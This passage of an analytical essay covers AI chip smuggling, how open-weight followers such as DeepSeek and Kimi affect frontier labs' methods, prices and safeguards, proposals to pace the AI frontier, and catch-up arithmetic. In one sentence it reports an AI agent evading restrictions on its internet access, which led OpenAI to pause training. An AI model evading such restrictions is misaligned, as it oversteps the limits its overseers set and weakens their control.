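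A large national total of smuggled chips is weak evidence that anyone has assembled a frontier cluster from them. If all 660,000 H100-equivalents were in one cluster, they could repeat the Grok 4 training run in a month. The appliance company's 2,400 chips would take 22 years, though they could repeat the final run of DeepSeek's V3 in about seven weeks. Epoch AI's evidence comes mostly from exporters and dealers, so it doesn't show how many smuggled chips any one laboratory has.

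### From these markets to a ban on training

Chip smuggling is good evidence that a company can obtain restricted hardware when its own government doesn't object, but much weaker evidence that a laboratory could do so if its government wanted to close it. Smugglers also depend on a large legal industry that makes chips for other customers. If an international ban stopped production of advanced AI chips, smugglers would have only the existing stock, which would gradually wear out.

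Bitcoin mining is better evidence about people who break the law of the country they work in. It supports the claim that thousands of machines can keep running for years after a national ban, particularly where local officials benefit. It doesn't show that anyone could hide a single site large enough for frontier training, because miners don't need one.

More determined enforcement might have further reduced both chip smuggling and banned Bitcoin mining. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the US agency responsible for export controls had about $55 million a year for enforcement. A government that considered illegal training a threat to national survival would presumably spend more.

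Venezuela's government bans Bitcoin mining but continues to mine. It reaffirmed a nationwide ban in May 2026, yet the country's estimated hashrate rose by about a fifth between March and June, to 6 EH/s. According to a specialist cited by Philpot, the state operates most of the machines, while the authorities pursue private miners who draw power from the residential grid. A government could similarly close private AI laboratories while continuing to train models itself.

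## How developers who trail can change the frontier

A developer can affect the frontier without reaching it. Within a week of DeepSeek releasing R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring forward some releases. His remark shows that OpenAI was paying attention to a trailing developer, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI sped up. Trailing developers might also change the leaders' methods, their prices, the value of their safeguards and their willingness to slow down, though the evidence for each is uneven.

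### Methods that other laboratories adopted

DeepSeek published its two best-known methods, and other developers have documented using them. One of them, multi-head latent attention (MLA), saves memory. A language model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read. A conventional design with the dimensions of DeepSeek's V3 would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA compresses them to 576, about a fifty-seventh as many. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes using MLA.

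GRPO has spread more widely. It scores attempts against one another, so it doesn't need the second model that an older form of reinforcement learning trains to predict each score. Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen3, Mistral for its reasoning model Magistral and Nvidia for Llama-Nemotron. Alibaba and Nvidia have far more hardware than DeepSeek, so methods do spread from developers with less hardware to those with more.

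None of those companies was setting the frontier, however. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't explain how they build their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether they adopted DeepSeek's methods, had already found something similar, or tried them and preferred their own. One clue is that OpenAI's gpt-oss models, published with open weights in August 2025, use grouped-query attention, an older and common technique in which parts of the model share keys and values. With eight shared sets of keys and values, a model with V3's dimensions would store 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, about 3.6 times as many as with MLA. A leader could reasonably do without that saving. But outsiders can't infer from gpt-oss what OpenAI uses in its best closed models.

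Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in an early 2025 interview that DeepSeek had made "some important innovations". In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he also says that DeepSeek's low costs fit an existing trend of costs falling roughly fourfold each year. His praise does not show that Anthropic adopted DeepSeek's innovations. If leading developers did adopt one, DeepSeek would have helped advance the frontier without getting any closer to it.

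### Prices and the threat of entry

In the early 1980s the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed the theory of contestable markets, in which the mere possibility of a new competitor keeps prices down. If a monopolist charges well above cost, another firm can enter, undercut it, and leave with a profit when the monopolist responds. A monopolist who expects this keeps prices low from the start.

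In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson applies the idea loosely to AI. He argues that if the leading companies raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would switch to open models, which hosting companies generally offer for less than a tenth of the price per token.

The theory requires a competitor that can leave the market without losing much, and Alderson concedes that a developer who trains a frontier model cannot. Suppose a new developer has to spend $500 million on a model that would earn $50 million a month at current prices. Those prices must last ten months for the developer to break even, but the leaders can cut theirs in a day. A developer who expects a price cut will stay out of the market.

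Running a model that someone else has published is much less risky. A hosting company can rent chips by the hour and stop when the business no longer pays. Publishing the weights therefore makes the market for running that model contestable, even though the market for building the next one isn't. Competition between hosts then limits what a closed developer can charge:

highest closed price = open price + extra value of the closed model

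Suppose an open model performs a task for $1 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a closed model succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and each failure costs the customer $20. The closed model reduces the cost of failures by an average of $2 per task, so the customer will pay up to $3 for it. If a better open model then succeeds 88 per cent of the time, still for $1, the most the customer will pay for the closed model falls to $1.40.

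A leader in this position can cut its price or improve its model. Alderson compares the leaders to drug companies, which he says lower their prices and concentrate on newer treatments when generic copies appear. If he is right, followers push the leaders to advance faster. But the comparison is weaker on prices. The economists Richard Frank and David Salkever found in 1997 that American makers of brand-name drugs tended to raise prices after generics arrived, because the customers who stayed were the least sensitive to price.

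The evidence from AI prices is also mixed. The table shows list prices per million output tokens for three cases in which closed models got cheaper soon after a strong open release.

| Open release | What happened to closed prices | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | OpenAI launched o3-mini 11 days later at $4.40, compared with $12 for o1-mini | OpenAI had already announced o3-mini in December |
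| Updated R1, May 2025 | OpenAI cut the price of o3 from $40 to $8 in June | OpenAI said it had made the model cheaper to run |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Anthropic charged $25 for Opus 4.5, compared with $75 for Opus 4.1 | Google and OpenAI sold competing closed models for less |

By contrast, Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for each new Claude Sonnet model from March 2024 to September 2025, even though the models improved and V3, R1 and Kimi K2 were released during that period. Closed developers also compete with one another, so we can't tell from the timing of a price cut how much open models contributed.

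Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users have moved to cheaper options such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and the low-effort setting of Kimi K3. It lists Kimi K3's maximum setting among the expensive models, so an open model isn't always cheap.

### Capabilities that nobody can recall

A company can withdraw a closed model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, then restored it. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model, because it doesn't control the copies.

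Governments could still order hosting companies to stop offering published models, which would make the largest models less convenient to use. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. Holding them in memory would take 18 H100s, which cost $36 an hour to rent at $2 each. Few people own that much hardware, but many criminals could afford to rent it for a day.

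A safeguard that applies only to closed models therefore works only until open models catch up. AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, which implies an open equivalent between August and November. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If the lag holds, an open model should match even its restricted cyber capabilities between January and April 2027, whatever OpenAI decides about access.

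Such a safeguard is still useful because it keeps the newest four to seven months of progress away from most attackers, as long as the leaders keep improving and the lag stays the same. But it protects each capability for only four to seven months.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* predicts a Chinese equivalent of Mythos within months. More generally, it predicts that any concern about the best American model will apply to a Chinese one about six months later. Whether this happens depends on the developer's choices as well as its abilities, as Moonshot's restrictions on Kimi K3.1 Pro show.

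Open models also complicate legislation. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in 2026 by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would require developers to provide safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create an emergency power to shut models down. Critics objected that a regulator could use this power against open models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any open model under any circumstances. The emergency power illustrates his point, since officials could shut down a company's service but not the copies of a model on other people's machines.

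Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to the programmer Simon Willison, but it wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Leading developers have also changed their services to make copying harder. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

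These figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences, and followers can still learn from a coding model's actions, which remain visible when they run on the customer's machine. Still, the new defences are better evidence than the price cuts that followers influence the leaders, because the leaders adopted them specifically to stop followers.

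### Rivals as a reason not to slow down

A leader that fears being overtaken may refuse to pause even when it thinks a pause would be safer. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to stop development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

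That competitor could be another leading closed company. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google would probably overtake it before any open developer did. If the leading closed companies agreed to stop together, open developers would matter more to the decision because they would be the closest remaining rivals.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories argue that no company or country can slow progress alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that they aren't asking for a slowdown now, only for mechanisms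 that would make one possible later.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but each has reason to keep going whatever the others do.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower progress in capabilities, though not for a halt to training. He proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks.

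The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder wants to hold back rivals who won't slow down. He aims to prevent China from overtaking the United States by restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft and acting against unauthorised distillation.

The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei is asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. It cites a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that uses game theory to study two competitors. In one outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The model implies that the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. As the article describes it, though, the model doesn't include how much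 the laggard learns from the leader. If the leader's pause also slows the laggard, the laggard gains less by sprinting.

Other critics doubt Amodei's motives or his right to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it wants to control. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would protect Anthropic from smaller companies. It also says that open models may be Anthropic's greatest long-term competitors, and that Amodei's essay never mentions them. The state newspaper China Daily, quoted by Tom's Hardware, calls the proposal partly an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance". If these critics are right, trailing developers influence the leaders mainly by giving them a reason to seek protection. The proposal could serve both safety and profit, so the companies' support for it doesn't show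 which motive matters more.

People also disagree about whether China is a serious obstacle to a slowdown. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers China too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

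In a second essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says.

### The pauses of 2026

Both leading companies paused some of their work. Axios reported that OpenAI said in August it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, according to Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused training and some other uses of its most capable models after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access.

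Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. Global News sees the shorter period as a sign of commercial pressure.

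Nobody appears to have measured how these pauses affected open models' lag, and the effect would be hard to detect. At its recent pace, the frontier gains about 1.6 ECI points in six weeks, while Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 spans 11 points. The companies also paused different work at different times, so the frontier as a whole never stopped. Anthropic's pause in releases could shorten the measured lag while the company's unreleased models kept improving.

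AI's growing role in research may have more than offset the delays. According to Global News, the evaluation organisation METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If outsiders don't get the same benefit, the gap could widen despite a six-week pause.

### How long followers would need to draw level

A simple calculation shows how much time a longer, coordinated pause would give the leaders. Suppose open models are four months behind and have been improving at the same pace as the leaders. Let p be the leaders' pace during the pause and f the followers' pace, both as a share of the old pace. The followers draw level after:

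months = 4 ÷ (f − p)

If the leaders stop completely and the followers continue at their old pace, the followers catch up in four months. If the followers slow to half that pace because they have no new models to copy, catching up takes eight months.

| Leaders' pace | Followers keep their old pace | Followers at three-quarters | Followers at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 4 months | 5.3 months | 8 months |
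| Half the old pace | 8 months | 16 months | never |

The second row is closer to Amodei's proposal, since he wants progress to slow but not halt. The leaders could then keep their position indefinitely if followers slowed as much as the leaders did.

Followers probably wouldn't slow down all at once, because at first they could keep learning from the leaders' last models. Suppose a share s of their old pace comes from their own work, and the benefit of copying shrinks in proportion to the remaining lag. If the leaders stop completely, the time needed is:

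months = 4 ÷ (1 − s) × ln(1 ÷ s)

This gives 5.5 months if followers' own work accounts for half their pace, 8 months if it accounts for a fifth, and about 10 months if it accounts for a tenth. Once they caught up, they would have nothing left to copy, so in the 8-month case they would advance at only a fifth of their old pace.

Published estimates suggest that copying helps trailing developers a great deal. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts America's lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. For a six-month lead, the second formula gives a catch-up time of one year when s is about a fifth. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. China would not need 13 to 14 months to catch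 up after a halt, however, because Chinese laboratories would keep what they had already learned.

Both estimates concern Chinese laboratories rather than open developers in general. A pause imposed on American companies would also stop Meta, while Mistral could continue. The estimates also rely on scarce evidence about distillation, and the comparison with s depends on the assumption that copying becomes steadily less useful.

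Amodei says he wants at least a year of breathing space. AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years or even decades. Without one, it thinks the United States could pause for a shorter time on its own and speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. It also argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments. If China could steal a new model soon after it was built, racing ahead would add little to the American lead, and a pause spent improving security might increase it.

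ChinaTalk considers a milder measure, in which American companies keep building but test new models for another six months before releasing them. Chinese laboratories learn from these models and would get them about six months later, so the balance between the two countries might hardly change. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had reached a similar conclusion from America's tenfold advantage in computing power, which it equates with a lead of one to two years. It considers the cost of safety measures too small to matter by comparison.

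To speed up in time, the leaders would need to know how close the followers were. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Existing estimates partly support his doubts, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on one index and eight on another. If the leaders stopped completely and the followers kept their old pace, the followers would catch up in about two months by the first estimate and eight by the second.
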